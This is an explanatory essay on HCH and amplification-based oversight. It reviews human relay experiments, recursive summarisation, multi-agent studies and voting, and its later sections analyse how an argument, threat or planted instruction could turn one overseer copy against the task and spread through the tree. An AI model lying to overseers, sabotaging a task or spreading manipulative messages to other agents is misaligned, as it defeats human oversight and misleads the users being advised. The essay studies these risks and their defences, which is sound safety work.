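Dai was sceptical of HCH but thought Wentworth was too confident. Economists attribute much of the waste in firms and markets to people wanting different things, and most of it disappears from their models without that assumption. HCH has shared values and unlimited free labour, and Dai wanted to know why these would still not be enough.

Wentworth's answer was that prices and incentives also carry information, which people need even when they share a goal. A commenter supported this with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates were honest with each other but often spent hours a week negotiating over takeaway food and walks with friends. They then agreed that anyone could do as they liked if they paid one dollar per one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiation stopped. The story is a good example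 of a coordination problem without selfishness, although it also shows that a simple rule can fix one.

Shah also argued for HCH on the grounds that a company has to teach its procedures to every employee, while copies need to learn them only once, so a tree could use much more elaborate procedures. Wentworth accepted this, and said that if so much depended on it, it should play a bigger part in the proposals and people should be testing it on humans now. Shah also pointed out that 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, far larger than any organisation. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that the extra size is a reason for optimism only if small groups of copies already do better than one.

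Another defender of HCH described what a careful tree might do. The top node could send the question unchanged to many teams, which would try different approaches and criticise each other's work. Subquestions could include pointers to the questions above them, and copies could ask about anything ambiguous. The tree could even copy a hand-picked team with good tools instead of one person. Almost all of the tree's work could go into avoiding mistakes, since HCH doesn't have to be efficient.

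These measures would help with some of the failures in the experiments. A judge who could open the whole film review might have learned that the activists were adults. But the relay players already had the original puzzle and everyone's notes, and didn't have time to read them. Asking for clarification also takes time. In HCH a copy can't interrupt the one above, so it has to return a question as its answer, and the copy above must then spend part of its fifteen minutes explaining and asking again. Other copies could summarise the background, but they would need to know which parts matter.

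Wentworth objected mainly to the number of such replies. If the answer to every problem with HCH is that the people will do something sensible, the scheme depends on a long unwritten list of sensible things, and he wanted to see the list first. The defender replied that anyone who could write the full list would hardly need a person in the tree. That reply is fair when HCH is treated as a definition of good judgment. The defender conceded that Wentworth's case was stronger against iterated amplification, which has to be trained and can't practically include such elaborate precautions.

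### Which parts people could test

The effect of practice is probably the easiest to test. The same players could run relays for several months, agree on a format for notes, and then compete with people working alone on similar puzzles. If the relay teams were still far slower, that would weaken Shah's hope that a well-rehearsed procedure makes the difference. Researchers could also let judges follow pointers to the surrounding text, or compare shallow and deep arguments while having each judge read the same amount.

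Longer turns might matter just as much. Shah would have been significantly more optimistic about the relay if each player had had 30 minutes. A post titled *Have people given up on iterated distillation and amplification?* argues that iterated amplification doesn't require subproblems people can finish quickly, so Ought's failures aren't necessarily evidence against it. But longer turns would produce fewer training examples.

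Researchers can't copy a person to test whether shared values and a shared way of thinking solve the coordination problem, but they have built trees of language models, which are easy to copy. Researchers can use these trees to test whether misunderstandings still arise between identical workers, though a model may divide a problem differently than Hugh would.

Wentworth's broadest claim is much harder to test. He grants that people can split many problems, as assembly lines show. But he worries that aligning AI contains at least one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial, and no number of successes on puzzles and film reviews would rule that out. Both of Ought's experiments also needed an answer key. Project Euler provided one, and people who had read the whole review provided the other. HCH is meant for questions without an answer key, where a tree that overlooked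 something important could look just like one that didn't.

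## Summarising a book piece by piece

Researchers can find out what a tree has overlooked in a novel, because someone can read the whole book and compare it with the tree's summary. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, built a tree of language models that summarised entire novels, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they called this a form of iterated amplification in which a fixed program splits the task.

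The program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 450 words. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage in at most about 100 words. It then combined 10 to 13 of those summaries into one of at most 150 words, and repeated this until a single summary of up to 300 words covered the book. Most trees had four levels. Each node also received as many summaries of earlier parts of the book as would fit.

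The first round of summaries, at the bottom of the tree, removes the most words. According to Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books*, a short web page about the project, *Romeo and Juliet* has 25,433 words and the 72 summaries of its passages have 5,809 in total, a reduction of more than three quarters. The next level has seven summaries totalling 692 words, and the final summary has 116.

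People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two. Reading a passage took them about two and a half minutes and writing a summary took four, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours. Their tasks were therefore at the short end of the range Saunders had in mind for a node. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which consisted of other summaries at every level above the lowest.

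### What readers of the whole book thought

To test the model, OpenAI took 40 popular books from 2020, which were not in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. About 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and about 15 per cent got a 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes a 6 as similar to the average summary written by a person. Most of the model's summaries were well below that, and many read like a list of events.

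Ratings for whole books were also clearly lower than ratings for any single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating up the tree. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, and on combining their summaries, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. One possible reason is that the people giving feedback agreed less when the summaries were confusing. If so, human judgment was least reliable near the top of the tree, where it had the most influence on the final summary.

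Some errors began at the lowest level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage".

Other mistakes were easy to notice higher up the tree but hard to fix. The novel *In an Instant* has a narrator who dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In one summary, which readers rated 2 out of 7, her friend Mo dies in the crash instead, yet attends a wedding two paragraphs later. The narrator calls herself "I", so a short passage may not reveal who she is, which could be how the two got mixed up. Wu and colleagues thought it would have helped to let people consult the original when the summaries contradicted each other, but they didn't try it, partly because their models couldn't read enough text at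 once.

### One detail on its way up the tree

The paper also includes a summary of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* in which Harry's parents died in a car crash. That is the story his aunt and uncle tell him, but the wizard Voldemort murdered them. The summary doesn't mention Voldemort at all, even though GPT-3 had information about him. When the researchers renamed many of the characters, the model still changed "you-know-who" back to "Voldemort".

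A smaller detail from the same novel shows how this kind of loss happens. During Harry's first match of Quidditch, a game played on broomsticks, his broom tries to throw him off. His friend Hermione sees a teacher called Snape staring at Harry and muttering, so she runs over and sets fire to Snape's robes. On the way she knocks over another teacher, Quirrell. In the last chapter, Quirrell reveals that he was cursing the broom, that Snape was trying to protect Harry, and that the collision broke the curse by making Quirrell look away.

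The summaries below are invented, but they follow OpenAI's instructions and length limits.

| Level | What the node reads | What it writes about the match |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | About 450 words of the novel, including the collision | "Harry's broom tries to throw him off. Hermione sees Snape muttering and sets fire to his robes, and Harry regains control." |
| Second | 10 to 13 summaries of passages | "Harry wins his first match although Snape curses his broom." |
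| Third | Up to eight summaries from the second level | "Snape curses Harry's broom, and Harry suspects him of trying to steal the Stone." |
| Top | Two or three summaries, one of which covers the ending | "Harry expects to find Snape but finds Quirrell, who admits to cursing the broom." |

The lowest-level summary leaves out the collision because OpenAI had told people to penalise summaries that included small details, and the collision is a small detail within its passage. Since only the lowest nodes read the novel, no later node can put it back. The second node also states Hermione's suspicion as fact. By the time Quirrell confesses, the top node has one summary that blames Snape and another that blames Quirrell, and it can't read the match to check whether the confession fits.

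According to OpenAI, one advantage of the tree is that a reader can trace an event in the summary back to the original text. Tracing would quickly expose the story about the car crash, but a reader who doesn't know about the collision has nothing to trace. Wu and colleagues describe an even harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through many small hints. Each hint may be too minor for a chapter summary, even though together they form one of the book's main themes.

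HCH has an advantage over this tree because its nodes receive questions, so they know what to look for. The researchers tried something similar by giving every node a question about the book. The final text then correctly answered 29 of a sample of 100 questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. But they had to rerun the whole tree for each question, and somebody had to know what to ask. Before reading the last chapter, nobody would think to ask whether Hermione bumped into a teacher. After the confession, a careful top node could send the tree back to find out what interrupted Quirrell, if the novel was still available.

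### Keeping the original text within reach

Later systems give the top node that access. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the whole text as a variable in a running Python program. The top model first receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and opening words. It then writes code to search the text, cut it into slices and send the slices to other models with a question. The program stores their replies in further variables. If the top model prints something long, it receives only the beginning.

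This is a little like Hugh attaching his folder of repair records without opening it, except that the top model can look inside at any time. If the variable held *Harry Potter*, the model could search for every passage that mentions Quirrell and find the collision.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with an agent that summarises what it has read each time its memory fills up. The scores in the table are out of 100. GPT-5 was the top-level model. In the version with one level of helpers, the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the subquestions.

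| Task | GPT-5 alone | Repeated summarising | Text in a variable, no helpers | One level of helpers | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a large program | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions that draw on several of 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Classifying nearly every entry in a list and combining the results | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
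| Finding matches among nearly all pairs of entries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The documents are the best test of lost context. They were far too long for GPT-5 to read, and keeping them in a variable raised the score from 70.5 to 88.0 even without helpers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a much weaker model, GPT-5-nano, did the summarising to save money. GPT-5 could read the full text in the last two tasks, so the gains there had little to do with recovering lost details. Helpers were useful because the work consisted of many small, nearly independent jobs, which Wentworth would call a good place to divide a problem.

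Working out how to split a task can be harder than solving it once it is split. Zhang and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depended on each other. On the mathematical problems, it solved 26 per cent alone and only 5.6 per cent when it could use code and helpers as it liked. With hints from the researchers about how to split the problems, it solved 32 per cent. But on chess problems, it solved 36.6 per cent alone and 93 per cent with code and helpers, without hints.

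Adding levels did not reliably improve results either. GPT-5 kept improving on pairs of entries, but another model, Qwen3-Coder, fell from 48 to 26 on the classification task when its helpers could have helpers of their own. Both it and the copies it called often made mistakes in their code. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated the main experiments with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. One level of helpers improved results on complex tasks but made simple searches worse, and deeper trees did much worse because the models sent out redundant subquestions. In November 2026, *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) still used a single level of helpers and cut off any printed output after 20,000 characters. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about a tree with ten levels, let alone a hundred.

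### Misunderstandings between agents

Other systems give several language models different roles, such as programmer and tester, and let them talk to each other. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,642 transcripts from seven such systems, which failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of their tasks. It sorts the failures into 14 types, some of which resemble lost context. An agent may forget part of the conversation, withhold something another agent needs, or proceed on a wrong assumption instead of asking. In one transcript, the login kept failing because an agent knew what form a username had to take but didn't tell its supervisor, and the supervisor never asked.

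Forgetting and withholding information together made up less than 5 per cent of the failures. Failing to ask for clarification was more common, as were missing or faulty checks of the finished work. This weakens the hope that helpers will ask when they are unsure, since these agents had no reason to deceive each other and could have sent a message. However, these were early systems, and they got more tasks right when Cemri and colleagues described the agents' roles more clearly or added a step that checked the result against the overall goal.

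Two follow-ups from 2026 found similar problems. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues examined 3,211 failed attempts in which agents discussed a task over several rounds. Most attempts failed because the agents didn't correct errors or settled on a bad joint answer, rather than because of isolated mistakes in the first round. Many failures began when the agents first saw each other's replies, and sometimes a correct minority gave way to the majority. HCH should suffer less from this kind of conformity, because copies working on neighbouring subquestions don't see each other's answers.

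It has less protection against a failure described in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), where agents passed a forecasting question along a chain. In one case, the later agents gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. A node in HCH that trusts its helpers could do the same. In the table about Quirrell, for example, the second node writes that Snape cursed the broom, and the third repeats it.

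### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The best evidence that a large group of models can work together comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down. The agents proved that the equations can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time.

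OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that the agents worked in groups and could message others in their own group. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution to build on. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the work cost millions of dollars.

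A group larger than most companies solved a problem that had been open for about 90 years, which counts against Wentworth's more pessimistic suggestion that bureaucracies get worse as they grow. It is less clear how much the agents gained from working together. OpenAI hasn't reported how far a single agent would have got with the same computing power, or how far 10,000 agents would have got without exchanging messages. The model was also considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, so some of the success is due to the ability of the individual agents.

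The agents also worked very differently from people with fifteen minutes each. They sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in solving the problem. If 10,000 agents did this work, each sent around 270 messages and wrote the equivalent of nearly ten million words on average, whereas a copy of Hugh writes a few subquestions and one answer. The groups also started from a full statement of the problem, while most nodes in HCH see only a small part of it. Staff watched the whole effort and could move agents to whatever looked most promising.

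The step most like the book experiment was when Codex picked out each group's best insights. An idea that seemed minor could have dropped out there, just as the collision did. But losing an idea does less harm in a search for a proof than in a summary, which still looks finished when a detail is missing. In a search, another group may find the idea again, and if nobody does, the search takes longer or fails.

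The agents' answer could also be checked. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so it would have exposed any gap caused by a misunderstanding somewhere in the 2.7 million messages. People still need to make sure that the Lean version states the right theorem, but that is a much smaller job than checking the proof. Ought's players could similarly check their answers with Project Euler's answer checker, but HCH would usually have neither tool.

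## A message that turns an overseer against the task

The people and models in these experiments were trying to do their task, but a tree can also fail because an attack makes one of its nodes stop trying. Christiano uses "attack" for any sequence of messages after which an agent no longer cooperates with whoever it is talking to, and instead lies, withholds help or ignores instructions.

A copy can also fail by bad luck. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might want to see everything destroyed. If ten copies of him work on a question and one has such a day, the other nine can overrule it. But if all ten read the same clever argument for sabotaging the tree and it convinces one, it will convince the rest.

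### Voting against bad luck

Suppose each node fails with probability one in a million, independently of the others. The chance that a million nodes include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Christiano uses the term *reliability amplification* for combining nodes so that random failures become rarer. The simplest version gives every question to three copies and takes the majority answer. If each copy fails with probability a, at least two fail with probability 3a²(1 − a) + a³, which here is about three in a trillion.

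| Tree | Questions | Chance of at least one failure | Same, with three copies voting on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels of helpers, 100 per node | 10,101 | 1% | 0.000003% |
| A tree of a million nodes | 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.0003% |
| Ten levels including the top, ten subquestions per node | 1.1 billion | Almost certain | 0.3% |

The last column assumes that nothing goes wrong in the vote. Schulman (2003) analyses the same problem in circuits built from unreliable parts. If v is the chance that most of the inputs are wrong, and the component that takes the vote fails with probability δ, the result is wrong with probability (1 − δ)v + δ(1 − v). If a copy of Hugh counts the votes and also fails one time in a million, the error rate is back to about one in a million, so a simple program should do the counting instead.

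Most questions for HCH also have many acceptable answers, so three honest copies may give three different ones. In Christiano's scheme, the copies talk for a while, each proposes an answer, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. Voting helps only if honest copies can recognise good proposals. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell the good from the bad and pick at random, voting never brings the error rate below 1 per cent. The discussion also uses up time the copies need to answer the question.

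Voting can work extremely well when each step has a single right answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of over a million moves without a mistake. For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability p and there is one rival answer, the right one wins with probability pᵏ/(pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves a 66 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere in the puzzle, but a lead of four cuts this to 1 per cent.

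The method requires that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one. At p = 0.4, a model on its own is wrong 60 per cent of the time, and requiring a four-vote lead raises this to 84 per cent.

### Ten copies with one weakness

An attack creates this situation because most copies that read the message will give the wrong answer. If a message turns nine in ten readers, it has a 97 per cent chance of turning at least two out of three.

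The more strongly voters' mistakes are correlated, the less each extra vote adds. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses a standard formula, in which N voters with correlation ρ count as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred voters count as about nine, and even a billion count as no more than ten. At ρ = 1, any number of voters counts as one. Exact copies of Hugh who read the same message in the same circumstances are close to this case. Repeated answers from one language model vary more, but adding votes only brings accuracy closer to the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

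A panel of Hughs shares all of Hugh's blind spots, whereas those of different people partly cancel out. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors when they oversee models more capable than themselves. Replacing the people with models may not add much variety either. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) suggests that AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones because the models share weights, data and training.

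Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar distinction in a 2021 discussion with Shah. Garrabrant said that training can cope with people who occasionally ignore instructions, but if they reliably ignore them on one type of question, the model learns to do the same. A commenter on Christiano's proposal wondered whether random failures were worth worrying about. The commenter expected an agent to turn uncooperative because of something in its input, in which case voting would make matters worse on the dangerous inputs.

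### From one copy to the top of the tree

In the tree that advised Hugh about his car, node A1 read the repair records to find out which parts would fail. Suppose somebody had left a leaflet with them arguing that keeping an old car on the road is so wrong that a decent person should lie to prevent it. Suppose also that A1 had a few minutes to think about this argument and found it convincing.

A1 could lie and report that the clutch, gearbox and steering will all fail, at a cost of £5,000, instead of reporting a £700 clutch. Node A is still honest, so it adds the £1,400 repair, spreads the total over three years, adds £2,000 for fuel, insurance and tax, and returns "about £4,100 a year". The top copy compares this with £3,100 for a used car and tells Hugh to scrap the old one, even though the leaflet turned only one of the seven copies.

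A1 could also repeat the argument in its reply to node A. Node A is the same man, so the argument will probably convince him too. He can pass it down in new subquestions, which convinces the copies that might have contradicted A1, and up in his answer, which convinces the top copy. The top copy can then send it to B's branch, where nobody has seen the repair records. By this point, asking more copies for a second opinion would only produce more agreement.

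In an ordinary organisation, someone might object to the message before it reaches the top. If each of ten people has an independent one-in-ten chance of seeing through it, it gets past all of them about 35 per cent of the time. If the ten are copies of one person, a message that gets past the first will probably get past the rest.

David Udell, who wrote about this problem as a philosophy PhD student, thinks that attacks produced inside the tree are much more worrying than those a node finds by chance. He compares the first to reading books that somebody has picked out to convert you, and the second to reading library books at random. A turned copy is also unusually good at choosing arguments, because it knows what convinced it and is writing to another copy of itself. It may not need to fit the whole argument into one reply, since, as one commenter pointed out, a short message only has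 to get the node above to ask a question that continues the conversion.

Language models that work together have a comparable problem. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), malicious instructions that reach one model can pass to others through their normal communication. Trust between cooperating agents can therefore let an attack spread. This is weaker evidence of how easily a person would fall for one, since a model may follow a planted instruction without being persuaded of anything.

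### Arguments that change what people want

At the 2021 discussion, audience member Donald Hobson guessed that a small HCH would roughly preserve human values, but that a big one would probably fill up with extremely infectious ideas that nobody really wanted. Udell later described three possible sources of such ideas.

Ideology is the most familiar example of such a message. In the political movements of the last century, speeches and books led some people to give up their old goals and adopt demanding new ones, such as winning more converts. Udell doesn't think this is a very serious threat to HCH, because its designers choose whom to copy. They can pick someone level-headed, warn them about arguments meant to manipulate their values, and record the person only when they are in a serious working frame of mind.

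This should help against familiar kinds of argument. Hugh's friends can say whether he falls for slogans, but they have never seen him read the best argument a billion copies of him could come up with. One participant in an online discussion compared people to image classifiers, which can fail badly on pictures slightly different from their training images. People might likewise behave sensibly in only a small range of situations. Another thought the comparison was weaker than it seemed, since people can notice something odd and reason about it slowly. The first agreed that this often protects people from each other, but expected it to fail against a more powerful search for persuasive messages, because intuition and careful reasoning can err in the same direction.

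Some arguments might turn a copy against the task without exploiting any flaw. Christiano proposed a test for whether an argument is more convincing than it should be. If you would no longer think you ought to be persuaded once you fully understood how the argument was going to persuade you, something is wrong with how you evaluate it. But an argument could pass this test and still convince Hugh that he has something better to do than answer the question.

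Joe Collman, another member of the 2021 audience, asked what a caring person would do if given a vast tree of helpers and asked "Do you like bananas?" Collman expected such a person to ignore the question and send back whatever information would do the most good. Collman roughly estimated that the expansion of the universe puts another two stars out of humanity's reach every second, so someone who judges actions by their results could find almost any ordinary question a waste of time.

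Garrabrant answered that he wouldn't build an HCH out of someone who reasoned like that, and Shah wanted a person who tries to do what the user asks. Hobson added that a copy near the bottom with a small chemistry problem can usually help most by solving it, since other copies are already working on the larger goal. This is a good reason for most nodes to stay on task, but it is less persuasive at the top, where a copy can see everything the tree has found and choose what to tell the user. Collman also doubted that anybody would stay obedient after enough reflection. If that is right, designers can't just look for the most conscientious person, because a strong conscience may make someone easier to sway with a moral argument.

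### A threat that comes with a proof

Udell worries more about threats. In Udell's example, a copy of the researcher uses a powerful theorem prover to look for unwelcome consequences of its model of the world. The prover returns a proof that someone will simulate many copies of the researcher and torture them forever unless the researcher acts in a certain way. The researcher looks for a mistake in the proof, finds none, and gives in. Decision theory, the theory of rational choice, studies threats of this kind, in which one party predicts how another will respond.

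Udell acknowledges that nobody has yet found a convincing argument of this kind. A valid proof would not by itself make the threat credible, because it would be only as reliable as its assumptions about who has the means and motive to carry out the threat. A calm person with plenty of time might dismiss it on those grounds, but Christiano had already mentioned that a person considering a thought experiment about simulation and torture might panic and answer irrationally. If the proof is too long to check in the time available, a node would naturally send it to other copies, exposing them all to the threat.

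Udell suggested that nodes might refuse questions about decision theory, as part of a wider set of rules. Dai asked what the tree would do if a competitor or potential partner actually posed such a question. This worried Udell too, since the remaining work on alignment may require a good deal of decision theory. Udell hoped that HCH could do the useful parts and avoid the most dangerous ones, as some people who study the subject already try to do, but called this answer inadequate and said the problem would need its own project.

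### Strings no human has read

The third source is a short text, perhaps one that looks like nonsense, that would change a person's goals directly, without an argument, much as certain flashing lights can cause a seizure. Udell thinks such texts plausibly exist because the brain did not evolve to be secure against every input.

There are about 10⁴⁰¹ possible 280-character messages made from 26 letters and a space. If a trillion people had each read a trillion different messages, they would have seen only 10²⁴ of them, so past experience is almost no guide to most of the possibilities. But with so many possible messages, it is also very unlikely that anyone would find a dangerous one by choosing letters at random. The risk comes from a computer search that keeps the messages that score best on some measure, especially if the score depends on how a reader reacts.

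It is also unclear whether a nonsense text could spread, because it would have to make each reader reproduce it accurately as well as change what the reader wants. A commenter thought the more important danger was patterns of ordinary human behaviour that repair themselves when a message changes slightly. Udell found this persuasive and admitted thinking mainly of things like the flashing lights.

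### How often people think up an attack

Udell argues for optimism on the grounds that human thought alone rarely produces attacks. In all their long history of thinking and writing, people have produced few texts that can turn a careful reader. If the copies stick to ordinary human reasoning and never run open-ended computer searches, they should rarely encounter such a text.

For trees of moderate size, the numbers support Udell. The tree with ten levels and a day per person does about three million years of thinking, and the world's eight billion people together live through that much time in a little over three hours. If that much human thought regularly produced irresistible arguments, people would have noticed. History is much less informative about the group of 2¹⁰⁰ copies that Shah mentioned, which is far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

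The comparison also ignores how a tree differs from human persuaders. Most people spend little time trying to change anyone's deepest goals, and those who try usually write for a crowd. A tree can put all of its effort into one line of thought, with each copy building on what others found, so it may reach ideas that no single person would have time to reach. Once a copy has turned against the task, it can also test arguments on fresh copies of the person it wants to convince, which no propagandist has been able to do. History is therefore better evidence that the first attack will be rare than that later attacks will be rare.

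The claim also covers only human thought. Udell's imagined researcher has a powerful computer in the office, and in the example of the threat, a program found the proof. Udell would forbid the most dangerous searches, which makes the tree less useful, and would have other nodes look for copies that have turned against the task. Udell reports Christiano's intuition that such deliberate defences should use computing power more efficiently than accidental attacks. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't apply to someone who attacks the tree on purpose.

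### A harmless question from outside

Dai pointed out that an adversary outside the tree could run the search that the tree's copies are forbidden to run. A hostile AI might look for a question that seems innocent but leads some part of HCH to produce an attack on itself. Reading the question carefully before letting it in would not necessarily help, because the question itself wouldn't contain the attack.

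Suppose someone asks Hugh's tree, perhaps for a school debate, which argument against owning a car a man like Hugh would find hardest to answer. A conscientious tree would collect arguments, have copies try to refute them, and pass on the ones that survived. This is a good way to find an argument that would turn Hugh against the task, if one exists. A suspicious reader might spot the problem with this question, but a powerful search could choose a question whose connection to the attack is much harder to see.

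Udell replied that the proposal assumed AI-assisted adversaries did not yet have access to HCH. The proposal was meant to withstand only what the tree might come across in its own research. The assumption could be fair for a sealed system whose designers write every question. It is harder to defend if the tree reads recent papers, answers questions from the public, or advises people dealing with hostile AIs.

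Dai had already argued with Christiano about how strong an adversary such a system must withstand. Christiano would be satisfied with protection against attackers no smarter than the best AI anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system: prove it secure, or find its weaknesses before the attacker does. A proof would need a formal definition of that limit on the attacker's intelligence, which seemed very hard to write. Searching for weaknesses fails if the attacker is even slightly smarter than the defenders.

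### Steering questions towards people's mistakes

Questions can come to cluster around people's weak points even without a hostile outsider. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers a tree that consults people at its lowest level. Suppose these people answer one in a thousand ordinary questions wrongly. If the 10,101 questions in a tree were a random sample of ordinary questions, about ten of the answers would be wrong. But the trained debaters in Irving's scheme influence which questions people receive, and their strange behaviour could concentrate those questions where people fail. Most of the answers could then be wrong, even though nobody has become less reliable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a similar effect in research done by AI agents, where optimisation leaves the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely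 to catch.

Irving's remedy is a debate in which one side has an allowance to replace people's answers on a limited share of questions, and the other side wins only if its argument survives the replacements. Dai doubted that many arguments would survive, because any particular conclusion depends on a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and even a small allowance might cover every answer that matters. Dai also asked how anyone could measure the share of wrong answers without an answer key. Irving suggested giving teams of experts more time on some questions and comparing the results. Failing that, researchers could raise the allowance until the system stopped making progress and then lower it a little, though Irving agreed this was not a great solution.

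Both the allowance and a majority vote assume that people answer most of the relevant questions well. Christiano's own plan, which he called *security amplification*, was to make attacks harder to find with each round of amplification, without first identifying them. It relies on breaking a message into pieces too simple to turn the person reading them against the task.

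## Letting each overseer read only a few words

The leaflet in Hugh's repair records could turn node A1 because A1 read all of it. In Christiano's plan for security amplification, a program cuts the text into small pieces, each copy reads only one, and the copies work out together what the whole text means. The designers don't give the tree a list of its weaknesses to watch for, because they may have missed some and the attacker may be smarter than they are.

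### Reading a note one word at a time

Christiano calls the procedure *meta-execution*. Its basic unit is a message made of text and pointers. A pointer stands for another message or for a copy that can answer questions. A node can pass a pointer on without knowing what it stands for. It can also open a pointer, create a new copy, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked.

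Suppose Hugh's mechanic left a note that reads "The clutch will fail soon", and the tree has to find out whether the note predicts a repair. A simple program has put each word behind its own pointer. In the table, words in capitals are pointers.

| Node | What it reads | What it doesn't see | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | "Does NOTE predict a repair?" | All five words | Asks what NOTE claims and learns "that WORD2 will WORD4". Asks "Is WORD2 part of a car?" and "Does WORD4 mean to stop working?" Returns "Yes". |
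| Parser | "What does the sentence WORD1 WORD2 WORD3 WORD4 WORD5 claim?" | All five words | Asks five copies what kind of word each has read. Returns "that WORD2 will WORD4". |
| Second word | "clutch" | The other four words | Answers "a noun" and, later, "yes, part of a car". |
| Fourth word | "fail" | The other four words | Answers "a verb" and, later, "yes, to stop working". |
| Remaining words | "The", "will" or "soon" | The other four words | Answer "an article", "a verb that marks the future" and "an adverb of time". |

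The overseer at the top node gives the right answer without knowing that the note is about a clutch. If Hugh wants the name of the part, a program has to get the tree to spell it out. The program queries the tree for the first character, then for the rest of the word, and identifies each character through yes-or-no questions about its numerical code.

The system never alters anything it has created. When a node asks a copy a question, the system creates a second copy that remembers the exchange and keeps the original, which has no memory of it. The copy that read "clutch" can therefore answer the question about cars without remembering the one about grammar. The whole process also has a budget of perhaps a billion operations. Opening a pointer or sending a message uses one operation, and a node has to share its budget with the copies it asks.

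Reading a long leaflet this way would be extremely slow. Christiano planned to spread the work over several rounds of amplification. One round would split a message into sentences, and a later one would split sentences into words. After trying meta-execution in a programming project, he was more optimistic that people could work like this, but he doubted that it was a practical way to automate programming soon.

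### What happens to an attack

Christiano considered a person who turns against the task on seeing, or even thinking of, the phrase "not playing solitaire". If the phrase occurs in the leaflet, no copy sees the three words together. A copy might still write the phrase by accident when rewording something, and an attacker who can predict the wording could try to make this happen, so the copies should choose their words partly at random. The phrase might still turn up, but in few enough places that voting can deal with it. If the trigger is as common as "one more", Christiano accepted that the method probably can't help.

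Arguments are harder to handle because somebody has to judge whether they are sound. A copy would read "Does CONCLUSION follow from PREMISE1 and PREMISE2?" instead of the argument against old cars, and decide how to find out. If it makes a mistake in one step, the tree can split that step further. But Hugh might find an argument convincing, find his reasons convincing when he reviews them in outline, find that review convincing, and so on. More rounds of review would not protect him from such an argument. Christiano wasn't sure that it would count as an attack, since passing every review suggests that an argument is good. He also struggled to think of a plausible example that was plainly wrong.

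Some judgments are intuitions that nobody can split. If Hugh might panic at a thought experiment, the tree can vary the details, compare his reactions across similar cases, and treat each reaction as only one piece of evidence. This works when the panic depends on the wording, but not if his intuition is wrong about every version.

### Why a subquestion should be simpler

To make this more precise, Christiano needed a measure of how simple a question is. He imagined asking a well-meaning person to choose questions at random. The person might type random letters, or recall an event and ask about it. Half of the time, the person picks a random question, imagines the tree answering it, and chooses one of the subquestions that come up. Let µ(Q) be the probability of ending up with question Q. Its complexity is

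k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability.

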